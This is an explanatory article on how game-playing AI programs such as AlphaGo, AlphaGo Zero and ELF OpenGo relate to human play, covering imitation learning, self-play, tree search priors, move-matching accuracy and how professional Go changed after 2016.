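# What happens to human-like play when game-playing AI moves from imitating people to self-play

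## Imitation, self-play and the measurement of human-like play

The strongest programs for games such as Go, chess, StarCraft and Diplomacy rely on a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the program's play, and it comes in two main kinds. In imitation learning, also called supervised learning or behavioural cloning, the network trains on records of human games until it can often predict the move a person made. In self-play, it trains on games that the program plays against itself or its earlier versions, with winning as the reward. Some programs use only one of these methods. Others start with human games and then switch to self-play, which raises the question of what self-play does to the behaviour they learned from people.

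A network trained to copy people picks up some of their dispositions, which are stable tendencies to choose some moves over others in a given kind of position. Some of these dispositions are good play, some are mistakes, and others are customary choices among equally good moves. Training the network to win might erase these dispositions (overwriting) or leave them intact. A program that never saw a human game might still arrive at human moves because they are good (convergence). Telling these outcomes apart requires some knowledge of how the programs work and how researchers measure whether play is human-like.

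### Go and chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but they can be captured. Under the rules in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, a player captures a connected string of stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it, and then removes the whole string from the board. The game ends when both players pass, and the one who has surrounded more territory wins. Strong amateurs hold dan grades, which run from 1 dan to about 7 dan.

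Each chess player starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares, and each of the six kinds of piece moves differently. FIDE's *Article 1*, the opening of the international federation's Laws of Chess, defines the objective as checkmate, an attack on the opponent's king that leaves the opponent with no legal move.

Chess and Go involve no chance, and both players see the whole board, so in principle a computer could find the best move by trying every continuation. In practice there are far too many. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that chess typically has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts 150 moves. That makes roughly 35⁸⁰ continuations in chess and 250¹⁵⁰ in Go.

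### Policy and value networks

Two kinds of network reduce the search. A value network takes a position and estimates who will win from it, so the program doesn't have to play every line out to the end. A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on a handful of moves. A single network with two outputs can do both jobs.

Imitation learning trains the policy network directly on human moves. The network takes a recorded position and outputs move probabilities, and training adjusts the weights so that the move the human played becomes a little more likely. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network this way on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The network played its most likely move without looking ahead, and beat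 GnuGo, an older program that does look ahead, in 97 per cent of games.

Imitation training does not distinguish good moves from common ones, so the network also learns popular errors. It also tends to be weaker than the players it imitates. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, noted that Go networks trained this way had not got past the middle expert level on online servers, although they had trained on the games of top experts and masters.

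Self-play trains on the result of the game, usually +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, instead of records of human games. Moves that lead to wins become more likely, so training tends to discourage human habits that lose games. It neither discourages nor preserves habits that don't affect the result.

### Tree search, step by step

Most strong Go programs, and many chess programs, look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of immediately playing the move their policy network rates highest. MCTS builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. In AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, each simulation goes as follows.

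1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the tree downward, taking the highest-scoring move at every step, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree and stores the policy network's probability for each legal move there. These stored probabilities are the search prior.
3. Evaluation: the value network estimates who will win from the new position.
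4. Backup: the program carries that estimate back up the path it took. Each move on the path adds one to its visit count and updates its average value.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its self-play games, which took about 0.4 seconds per move. For its strongest play, it chose the move its simulations had visited most.

The score in the selection step decides how much the prior matters. For a move a in position s it is

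Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value of the move so far, P(s,a) is its prior, N(s,a) is its visit count, N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and c is a constant that the programmers choose. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the search visits the move more often.

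Suppose the program has two serious candidates. Move A is the popular one, with a prior of 0.60 and a value of 0.50. Move B has a prior of only 0.05 but a slightly better value, 0.55. The other legal moves share the remaining 0.35 of the prior, and we assume they are bad enough to ignore. Let the constant c be 1.5, as in the Go program ELF according to *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021). We also hold the values fixed, although in a real search they shift as the tree grows.

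After 100 simulations A has about 86 visits and B about 14. A's score is then 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.60 × 10/87, or roughly 0.603, and B's is 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.05 × 10/15, or 0.600. The search keeps the scores nearly level because a move that falls behind on visits gets a larger bonus. The program plays A, the move with the lower value. After 10,000 simulations A has about 1,770 visits and B about 8,230, so the program plays B. The choice therefore mostly follows the prior in a short search and shifts towards the values as the search gets longer.

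B overtakes A at about 1,100 simulations. The crossover is roughly the square of 2c × (gap in priors) / (gap in values), here 33 squared. Because of the square, it comes much later when the moves are close in quality. If B were better by 0.01 instead of 0.05, A would keep the lead until about 27,000 simulations. A human preference for a slightly weaker move can thus survive a good deal of search. The constant c matters just as much. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* found 0.15 the best setting on average for budgets of 16 to 512 evaluations, and with that setting B would overtake A within about ten simulations.

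### The loop from search back to network

AlphaGo Zero and its successors also use the search to produce training data. For each position in a self-play game, the program records the share of search visits each move received (π) and the game's eventual winner (z). Training then moves the network's move probabilities p closer to π and its value estimate v closer to z by reducing (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. This is distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the choices of a stronger process, here the network combined with search. The improved network supplies the prior for the search in the next round of games, the search improves on it again, and the cycle repeats.

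In this loop, the preference for A in the worked example shrinks with each round. At 1,600 simulations, the search gives A about 42 per cent of the visits. If the network learns to reproduce those shares exactly and the values stay fixed, the next search starts from a prior of 0.42 for A and 0.58 for B, and it gives A about 20 per cent. The round after that gives A 9 per cent. At 100 simulations the decline is slower, from 86 per cent to 81 and then 75, but it continues. So a search too short to change the program's move in any one game can still weaken its preference for that move over repeated rounds, because each round starts from the shares the last one produced.

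In real training, the values change and the network reproduces its targets only roughly, so the example shows the direction of the drift but not much about its speed. The drift depends on B being the better move. If the two moves had equal values, the search would divide its visits almost exactly in proportion to the prior, and the training loop would largely preserve the preference. Even then, AlphaGo Zero would alter the preference slightly, because it mixes random noise into the prior at the current position (with a weight of one quarter) so that the search may try any move.

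### Move-matching accuracy

The usual measure of human-like play is move-matching accuracy, the share of recorded positions in which a program's first choice is the move the human played. In Go, the network of Maddison and colleagues scored 55 per cent in 2014. In chess, Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of players at a given rating, reached 57.1 per cent in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026).

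Such figures are better judged against how well people predict one another's moves. When Maddison and colleagues gave the same task to one of their own number, a 6-dan player, the score was 52 per cent, with a margin of 5.8 points. Strong players often choose different moves in the same position, and a single player may choose differently on another day, so the highest achievable accuracy is well below 100 per cent, though its exact value is unknown. Individuals also differ from the average player at their level. *Matilda* (2026) reports that further training a chess network on one person's games adds 4 to 5 points of accuracy for that person, provided that at least 5,000 games are available.

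The score also depends on whose moves the test contains. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, point out that no single predictor can come near a perfect score at every level, since players of different skill play different moves. They therefore built nine test sets for their chess network Maia, each from games between players in the same 100-point band of rating, a measure of skill based on results. They excluded the first ten half-moves of every game, which players often memorize, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

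Those exclusions can change a model's measured accuracy. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept the hurried moves and gave their network the state of the clock. It matched 54.8 per cent of moves by players with more than half their time left and 59.1 per cent of moves by players with less than 5 per cent left. Comparing accuracies from two papers can therefore be misleading if the papers filtered their positions differently.

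A match also doesn't show why the program chose the move. Many positions have one good move, such as an obvious recapture, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every program they tested matched people more often as the gap between the best move and the second best widened. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns only from self-play, matched up to 46 per cent of human moves in their tests.

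Accuracy also does not show whether a program makes mistakes as people do. Dziwniel and Lu compared their network with an otherwise identical one that had no clock information, and the two networks' overall accuracy differed by only 0.73 points. But when players had almost no time left, which is when people play worst, the humans blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves, the network with clock information on 11.4 per cent and the one without it on 9.5 per cent.

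### KL divergence and the human anchor

Accuracy depends only on a program's first choice, whereas Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole policies. It measures how much more surprising one policy's moves are, on average, to somebody who expects the other policy, and it is zero when the policies are identical. If people split evenly between two moves and a program always plays one of them, the divergence of the program from the human policy is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7. If the program always plays a move that people choose one time in a hundred, the divergence is about 4.6. Divergence measured from the program's side, as in these examples, is large when the program plays moves that people almost never make, while divergence measured from the human side is large when the program almost never plays moves that people do make.

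A human anchor is a penalty, usually a KL divergence, for moving away from a policy learned from human data. The program tries to maximize its reward for winning minus this penalty multiplied by a coefficient. A large coefficient keeps the program close to human play, while a small one lets it play almost purely to win.

Tree search already contains a penalty of this sort. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the share of visits the search gives each move tracks the policy with the best expected value minus a KL penalty for departing from the prior. The weight of the penalty falls roughly as c/√N, where N is the number of simulations and c is a constant. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) states this form explicitly. It generalizes the worked example, since a hundred times as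 many simulations make the penalty about ten times weaker.

Jacob and colleagues tested search guided by priors learned from human games, using 50 simulations a move. Without search, the Maia network for players rated 1900 to 1999 matched 53.2 per cent of their moves. With search it matched 54.3 per cent at c = 2, where the prior still counts for a lot, but only 52.4 per cent at c = 0.5. The corresponding figures in Go were 57.8, 58.5 and 57.1 per cent. A little search may have improved the predictions because people look ahead too. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had reported that 10 simulations reduced accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the choice of c probably explains much of the disagreement.

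Distillation updates the prior in a self-play loop after every round, so the penalty soon measures distance from the program's own recent play. An anchor instead keeps the human policy as the fixed point of comparison throughout training.

### Where human-like play can come from

A finished program may play like a person because it learned to from human data. It may also have arrived at human-like play independently, as AlphaGo Zero did when it found several standard human corner sequences after starting from random moves. Or an anchor to human play may be keeping it human-like, in which case the likeness could fade if the anchor is removed. The program's moves alone rarely show which explanation is right, so telling them apart depends largely on knowing how it was trained.

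| Training design | Example | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Maia (chess) | How closely a network can copy people |
| Self-play only | AlphaGo Zero (Go) | Whether play converges on human moves |
| Imitation, then self-play | AlphaGo Master (Go) | Whether human dispositions survive training to win |
| Self-play with a human anchor | Some Diplomacy agents | Whether an anchor preserves them, and at what cost in strength |

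Only the last two designs can test overwriting, because imitation alone doesn't train a network to win, and self-play alone gives it no human habits to overwrite. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned only from self-play, so its choice of an unfamiliar corner sequence doesn't show that self-play overwrote human habits.

If a program trained by imitation and then self-play still plays a human move, the move could be left over from imitation or rediscovered in self-play. The natural comparison is a program of the same design that starts from random weights. Human habits that bring no advantage are the best evidence of leftovers, since there is no reason to expect self-play to rediscover them. For an anchored program, the comparison is the same program trained without the anchor.

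## AlphaGo, 2016: a human-move network guides the search

In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in a formal match, becoming the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo contained a network trained only on human moves, and DeepMind also trained a copy of that network further through self-play. Silver and colleagues compared the two inside AlphaGo and found that the copy was the stronger player but guided the search less well.

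### Four networks and their training data

AlphaGo's training began with imitating human moves. Silver and colleagues used the same number of KGS positions as Maddison and colleagues, from games by players of 6 to 9 dan, and held back a million of them for testing. They trained a 13-layer policy network on the rest for about three weeks. It matched the human move in 57.0 per cent of the test positions, while the best network from any other research group had reached 44.4 per cent.

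The 57.0 per cent comes from a configuration that AlphaGo did not use in its matches, in which the network's output was averaged over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. This took 55 milliseconds per position. The match version used a smaller network without the averaging, which scored 55.4 per cent and took 4.8 milliseconds. When the two played each other without search, the more accurate network won 69 per cent of games. With search, the smaller network did better, and AlphaGo won only 5 per cent of games when it used the slower one, because it could examine far fewer positions.

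The second stage started from a copy of the imitation network. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not learn to beat just one opponent. If it won, training made each of its moves in that game a little more likely, and if it lost, a little less likely. This means a good move in a lost game becomes less likely, but such errors average out over many games. The stage lasted one day and covered 1.28 million games.

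Without any search, the copy then won more than 80 per cent of its games against the imitation network and 85 per cent against Pachi, an open-source program of about 2 dan that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. The previous best result against Pachi by a network trained only by imitation was 11 per cent.

The third stage produced the value network, which predicts the winner from a position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on the human games, but it memorized their results, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result. They then generated 30 million new games and trained it on one position from each. The imitation network chose the moves up to a random point, the next move was random, and the self-play copy played both sides to the end. The training position was the one just after the random move. The value network therefore learned who wins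 when the stronger self-play copy finishes the game, but from positions reached mostly through human-like play.

AlphaGo also had a small, fast policy for rollouts, which are simulated games that continue from a position to the end. This policy learned from 8 million positions in human games on another server, Tygem. It matched human moves only 24.2 per cent of the time but chose a move in two millionths of a second. AlphaGo evaluated each new position in the search by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout.

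| Network | Training data | Use in the match program |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy network | Human games on KGS | Search prior |
| Self-play copy | Its own games, starting from the imitation network's weights | None directly; it played the games that trained the value network |
| Value network | Results of the self-play copy's games | Half of each evaluation |
| Rollout policy | Human games on Tygem | Half of each evaluation |

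### Why the weaker player guided the search better

The search needs a prior probability for every legal move, and either policy network could supply it. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo performed better with the imitation network's probabilities, even though that network lost about four games in five to the self-play copy. They also report that a value network based on the self-play copy's play worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the imitation network's play. They don't say how large either difference was.

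Their explanation, which they qualify with "presumably", is that people select a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. The self-play reward makes this plausible. If one move wins slightly more often than another, training keeps shifting probability towards it, and nothing in the reward favours keeping the second move as a candidate. This doesn't hurt a network that plays its own first choice, but a search can correct a mistaken first choice only if it spends some simulations on the alternatives.

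In the earlier worked example, with priors of 0.60 for A and 0.05 for B, the better move B took about 1,100 simulations to overtake A. If self-play had sharpened the priors to 0.98 for A and 0.01 for B, with everything else unchanged, B would need about 3,400. A sharp prior speeds up the search when the move it rates highest is the best one, but it also makes a mistake slower to correct. A network that is right more often can therefore still guide the search less well if its errors are harder to correct.

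Silver and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and others would fit the same result. The value network had trained on positions reached by the imitation network's moves, so its estimates may have been most reliable where a human-like prior sent the search. The search settings may also have suited one network better than the other. But AlphaGo Zero's later success supports the explanation. Its prior came entirely from self-play, and it had learned to match the share of visits the search gave each move, which usually leaves some weight on several moves. This suggests that the problem with the 2016 copy was training a policy without search on wins and losses, rather than self-play itself.

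AlphaGo's strength depended heavily on a good prior. In a tournament between variants of the program, with five seconds a move, the full single-machine version had an Elo rating of 2,890. When Silver and colleagues replaced the imitation network's prior with that of a much simpler policy based on local patterns, the rating fell by 813 points, to 2,077. (On this scale, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 per cent of games.) Because this test replaced a good predictor of human moves with a crude substitute, it doesn't show how far AlphaGo would have fallen with the self-play copy as its prior.

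### Whether self-play overwrote anything

In the program that beat Fan Hui, self-play could not have overwritten the human habits in the search prior, because the prior came from the original imitation network and self-play changed only a copy. Any popular errors and customary choices the original had learned from KGS players therefore entered every search, and the value estimates determined whether AlphaGo acted on them. Human games also influenced those estimates, through the rollout policy and the opening moves of the value network's training games.

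The self-play copy could have lost its human-like play, since it is the one network here that learned first from people and then from winning. Silver and colleagues do not report how often it matched human moves, although they could have measured this on the million KGS positions they had held back. The 80 per cent win rate shows that its play had changed, but it may have departed broadly from human moves or only stopped making some common mistakes.

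Even if self-play narrowed the network's choice of moves, as Silver and colleagues presume, that would not settle whether its play had become less human-like. Suppose the imitation network gives its first choice a probability of 0.40, and a copy raises that to 0.95 and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. The two networks have the same move-matching accuracy because their first choices are the same, yet the KL divergence of the copy from the imitation network is about 0.7. The copy would still choose the move that people choose most often, but it would have lost most of the variety in human play. The KL divergence alone would not show that the first choice had stayed the same.

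The version that beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, in March 2016 is less well documented than the one that played Fan Hui. Silver and colleagues call it AlphaGo Lee in their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, which beat it 100 games to 0, and describe it as similar in most regards to the earlier program. Its networks were larger, and its value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including search, instead of games played by the self-play copy. The team repeated this step several times, so self-play influenced the evaluation more than before.

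"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" (2017) does not state which policy network supplied AlphaGo Lee's prior. Its summary of the earlier program suggests that a network refined by self-play guided the search, but the 2016 paper states that the imitation network did. The 2016 account deserves more weight because it is more specific and includes the comparison that led to the choice. AlphaGo Lee probably used the human prior too, judging by the general similarity of the two programs. Its successor, AlphaGo Master, trained a single network first on human games and then by self-play, so it is a better place to look for self-play overwriting what a network learned from people.

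### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one in Seoul. Move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo played as Black, became the best-known move of the match. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge, and it was on the fifth line, which is unusually high for such a move. Hassabis (2026), who co-founded and leads DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

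After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". Fan Hui gives the same figure in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* and attributes it to AlphaGo's own calculations. It is therefore a prediction by the program, presumably by its policy network, not a count of what people did in similar positions. The version that played Fan Hui learned to predict moves from strong players on KGS, most of them amateurs. If AlphaGo Lee did too, the figure is weak evidence of how likely professionals of Lee's rank were to play the move. A probability this small also can't be checked against a single position.

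Such moves may be less rare than the odds of 1 in 10,000 suggest. Google's post gives the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which Lee did play and which led to the program's only defeat. Google also chose both moves because they had proved remarkable, and over enough games some strong moves will have a very low predicted probability.

The estimate still helps explain the search. AlphaGo's search visits equally good moves in proportion to their priors, so a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would get its first visit after something like 10,000 simulations. AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them, so the actual prior may have been somewhat different. A short search would probably never have tried the move. But the distributed version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and could complete about 1,000 rollouts a second on each processor thread, so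 its searches could run far more than 10,000 simulations.

*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the move must have had a very high value to overcome such a low prior, and notes that this value came partly from the value network and partly from the rollouts. It also discusses whether the same trained program would have played the move again, given the randomness in its search. A lucky run of early rollouts could have given the move more visits than usual.

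Fan Hui's description of AlphaGo's decisions as "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play" fits AlphaGo Zero, but not the program that played Lee, which had learned from human games. That program could produce the 1-in-10,000 estimate only because it contained a model of what people play. If that model also supplied its prior, the network still had the human disposition against the fifth-line shoulder hit when AlphaGo played the move, and the search had assigned the move a value high enough to outweigh it. An observer who saw only the moves could easily have concluded that training had removed the disposition.

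There is some evidence that move 37 was good and not just strange. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) presents an analysis by KataGo, a later program whose main networks learned from self-play without human games. KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange of moves, which suggests that the move came from accurate evaluation of the position and owed little to how AlphaGo had learned.

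## AlphaGo Zero, 2017: training without human games

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It was trained without human games, so it had no habits learned from people for self-play to remove. It can still be used to study how many human moves a program finds on its own. To measure this, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on human games and tested how well each predicted professionals' moves.

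### Two runs from random play

Silver and colleagues built very little knowledge of Go into the program. They gave it the rules, a method for scoring finished games and a network whose layout matches the square board, and they used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. The network's input was the current board position, the previous seven positions and whose turn it was. Earlier programs were barred from filling in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that protect a group from capture. AlphaGo Zero had no such ban and had to learn from losing games that this is usually a terrible move.

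Training followed the loop of search and distillation described above. The best network so far played batches of 25,000 games against itself, and a newer network replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games. For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, the program chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always taking the most visited one. This kept the openings in the training data varied.

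The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it won all 100 games of a match against AlphaGo Lee, with two hours of thinking time per side, as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The second run again started from random play, but used a network of 40 blocks (groups of layers) instead of 20 and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. This version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, by 89 games to 11.

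The 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out human games, because the network's design also changed. To measure the effect of the design, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. In DeepMind's later tournament, AlphaGo Zero used its 40-block network and was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee.

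### The same design trained on human games

For that test, Silver and colleagues trained a 20-block network for three days to predict moves in the KGS games. They then scored it and the two self-play networks on professional games from GoKifu, an online collection of game records.

| Network | Training | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Human games on KGS, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
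| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The 5.3-point gap is between two networks of the same size, 20 blocks each. The 3.0-point gap involves a self-play network twice as deep, so part of that improvement may come from its size.

Both gaps are small, considering where the self-play networks started. With about 250 legal moves in a typical position, a random player would match a professional less than once in a hundred moves. Self-play raised that to about half, although nothing in the training rewarded agreement with people. The program learned from its own games and their results, and the professionals had never encountered it, so the most likely reason they agreed is that many professional moves are good and self-play found them too. In their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the program as having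 accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days.

Silver and colleagues emphasized how the program differed from human players. They noted that the self-play program was worse at predicting human moves than the human-trained one, but was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. To them, this suggested that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". The two readings are compatible, because a program can agree with professionals in most ordinary positions and still win nearly every game through the moves on which it differs.

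The last column of the table adds to the case for convergence. It gives the average squared error in predicting the winner, on a scale where rating every position even would score 0.25. Silver and colleagues write in their manuscript that the human-trained network predicted the results of professional games better, but the errors in their table show the opposite. The table is the better guide, and they probably meant to write "moves" instead of "results", because their next sentence is about move prediction.

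The network trained only by self-play predicted the winners of human games better than the network trained on human games. The difference is partly due to the training data. The human-trained network learned results from amateur games, and its error rose from 0.185 on unseen KGS games to 0.207 on professional ones. Silver and colleagues also gave results only a hundredth of the weight of moves in its training, to keep it from memorizing who won. Prediction error doesn't depend only on Go strength, because the winner of a human game depends partly on mistakes the players have yet to make. The stronger 40-block network, for example, did slightly worse than the 20-block one.

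### What one percentage averages over

A match rate such as 49 per cent includes positions with one obvious move. Silver and colleagues don't report how common these are, but suppose they make up 30 per cent of the test positions and all three networks get them right. On the remaining positions, the human-trained network would match 35 per cent of human moves, the 20-block self-play network 27 per cent and the other self-play network 30 per cent. These rates are still far above chance, but the 20-block self-play network would match about four-fifths as many human moves as its human-trained counterpart, compared with nine-tenths across all positions.

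The overall gap of 5.3 percentage points in matching professionals' moves could be even throughout the game or concentrated in the opening. In a 240-move game, a self-play network would show the same overall gap if it trailed the human-trained one by 21 points over the first 60 moves and matched professionals equally often after that. The differences are probably largest in the opening, because it offers many reasonable moves and players rely heavily on custom.

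Silver and colleagues also don't report how often the networks agreed with each other. Each network matches about half of the professional moves, but not necessarily the same half, so the overlap between the 49.0 and the 54.3 per cent could in principle be as low as 3.3 per cent of positions. It is surely much larger, because many moves are easy, but if self-play finds some professional moves that imitation misses, the two networks choose different moves in more than 5.3 per cent of positions.

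The human-trained network was also at a disadvantage because it learned from KGS games, played mostly by amateurs, but was tested on professional games. It matched 60.4 per cent of moves in unseen KGS games and 54.3 per cent in the professional games. A network trained on professional games might have scored higher on them, which would widen the gap with the self-play networks. The self-play networks have no score on KGS games. If they agree with people because they play well, they should match amateurs' moves less often than professionals' moves.

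All three figures are for networks playing their first choice without search. On DeepMind's scale, the 40-block network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The 51.3 per cent is therefore for a player slightly weaker than the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The full program often picks a different move from its network's first choice, so it may match professionals more or less often.

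### Corner sequences and ladders

The program and the professionals agreed on some individual patterns. Go players learn many joseki, which are sequences of corner moves traditionally considered fair to both sides. Silver and colleagues traced five common professional joseki through the 72 hours of the first run and recorded when each first appeared in self-play. Because a short sequence can turn up by chance among millions of games, they also plotted how often each one occurred.

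The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often changed several times during training. At 10 hours it most often played a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played a form of the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone on the third line from both edges, inside a corner where the opponent already has a stone. Professionals often played that sequence too. Later, AlphaGo Zero more often played a variation that professionals had not known.

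The episode shows that this kind of training can displace a sequence the program often played within about a day. It is less clear how much the change improved its play, because Silver and colleagues don't report how the winning chances of the old and new sequences differ. In the worked example earlier, the training loop largely preserves a preference between moves of equal value, which suggests that the new variation had some advantage. But the values in a real run are noisy, so the program could also have drifted from one good sequence to another.

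AlphaGo Zero developed in some ways like a human player. After three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, much like a beginner, and after 19 hours it handled the basics of territory, influence and the survival of groups. But it understood ladders only much later in training, to its developers' surprise. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a fleeing string of stones to one liberty and the defender extends it each time, so the string zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge and dies or meets a friendly stone that saves it. Human beginners learn ladders early because each reply is forced and they can trace the diagonal by eye.

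### ELF OpenGo: agreement levels off while strength rises

DeepMind didn't release AlphaGo Zero, so the most detailed independent evidence comes from a replication at Facebook. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) reimplemented AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and trained a 20-block network from random weights on about 20 million self-play games. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30.

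Tian and colleagues tracked how often the network's first choice matched the human move in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. The rate rose to about 46 per cent after roughly 125,000 of the 1.5 million training steps and stayed there. The network kept improving, drawing level with the prototype at about a million steps and beating it in 60 per cent of games by the end.

Most of the agreement with professionals therefore came early, and it didn't increase as the network grew stronger. The later gains in strength could have come from better estimates of who was winning, or from moves that professionals rarely chose. The network may also have changed its moves while its match rate stayed steady, gaining some matches and losing others. AlphaGo Zero's larger network matched professional moves more often than its smaller one, 51.3 against 49.0 per cent, but the two networks also differed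 in how long they were trained.

The 46 per cent rate is 3 points below that of AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network. The test games were different, so the gap is weak evidence of which program was more human-like. The gap shows that a change of test set or small differences in training can move the rate by about 3 points, which is also the difference between AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network and the human-trained one.

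Tian and colleagues also split the match rate by stage of the game. Agreement on moves 61 to 120 and on moves 121 to 180 rose almost together. They had expected the network to learn the endgame first, because the reward arrives only at the end and takes many rounds of training to affect play in the opening. Agreement on moves 1 to 60 lagged behind, and they traced much of the lag to a temporary fault in early training. The three rates settled at different levels, which they attributed to the greater choice of reasonable moves early in the game.

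Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions from games that the prototype had played on a public server for Go programs, and tested the network on them throughout training. Its ladder play generally improved while the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, stayed constant, worsened when the team cut the rate, and then recovered. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations a move helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training. In the games against professionals, its estimate of its winning chances sometimes dropped suddenly, and Tian and colleagues list ladders among the weaknesses that caused the drops. The professionals failed to hold on to the advantage.

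They suspect that the network's architecture makes ladders hard to learn. Its layers combine information from neighbouring points, so it has no natural way to follow a diagonal across the whole board, and it may memorize particular ladders instead of learning the rule. If so, the self-play networks learned to play many of the professionals' moves without learning one of the simplest skills behind them. Move-matching accuracy would barely reflect this, because professionals seldom play out a ladder that fails and few test positions will depend on one. KataGo, also trained by self-play, has similar gaps.

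### Professional play after 2016

The test games in *ELF OpenGo* end in 2015, before AlphaGo beat Lee, and the program was not trained on them. The program and the professionals could not have copied each other, so the 46 per cent is fairly clean evidence of convergence. The same test on games from a few years later would be much harder to interpret, because professionals had begun to study with the programs.

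*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Each move's score was 100 minus the percentage points of winning chances it lost compared with KataGo's choice. The scores changed comparatively little for 66 years. After 2016 they rose sharply, and players began to leave previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared 749,190 professional moves from before and after the public release of a strong program. After the release, move quality improved most early in the game, and players' moves matched the program's suggestions more often.

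A natural experiment suggests that the programs caused a rise after 2016, though it might have had other causes. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a paper on how AI has changed expert play, Korean players without access to a strong program during army service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. By 2019, almost every competitive professional in Korea was using ELF OpenGo to analyse games, according to a statement published by Facebook AI (2019).

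Shin and colleagues argue that players did more than memorize the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the scores for the remaining moves also rose after 2016. Scores also rose for moves 21 to 50, even though by move 21 the whole-board position was new in 99 per cent of games.

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale finds these tests unconvincing. Players memorize sequences for a single corner or side, and these hardly affect one another early on, so a position can be new as a whole even though every part of it is familiar. The blogger cites a practice game that stopped matching any game in the database at move 7, though both players were still relying on memorized local moves at move 36. Several early moves are also nearly equal in value, so a player who departs from KataGo's first choice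 may be playing its second or third. Shin and colleagues examined only the first 60 moves, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers had found no improvement after move 60.

The blogger's objection seems strong on whether people now understand Go better, and the data don't rule it out. The dispute matters less for move-matching accuracy. If professionals memorize the programs' corner sequences, they will match the programs more often in those positions, whether or not they understand why the moves are good. A self-play network would look more human-like when tested on games from 2020 than on games from 2010, because human play had changed.

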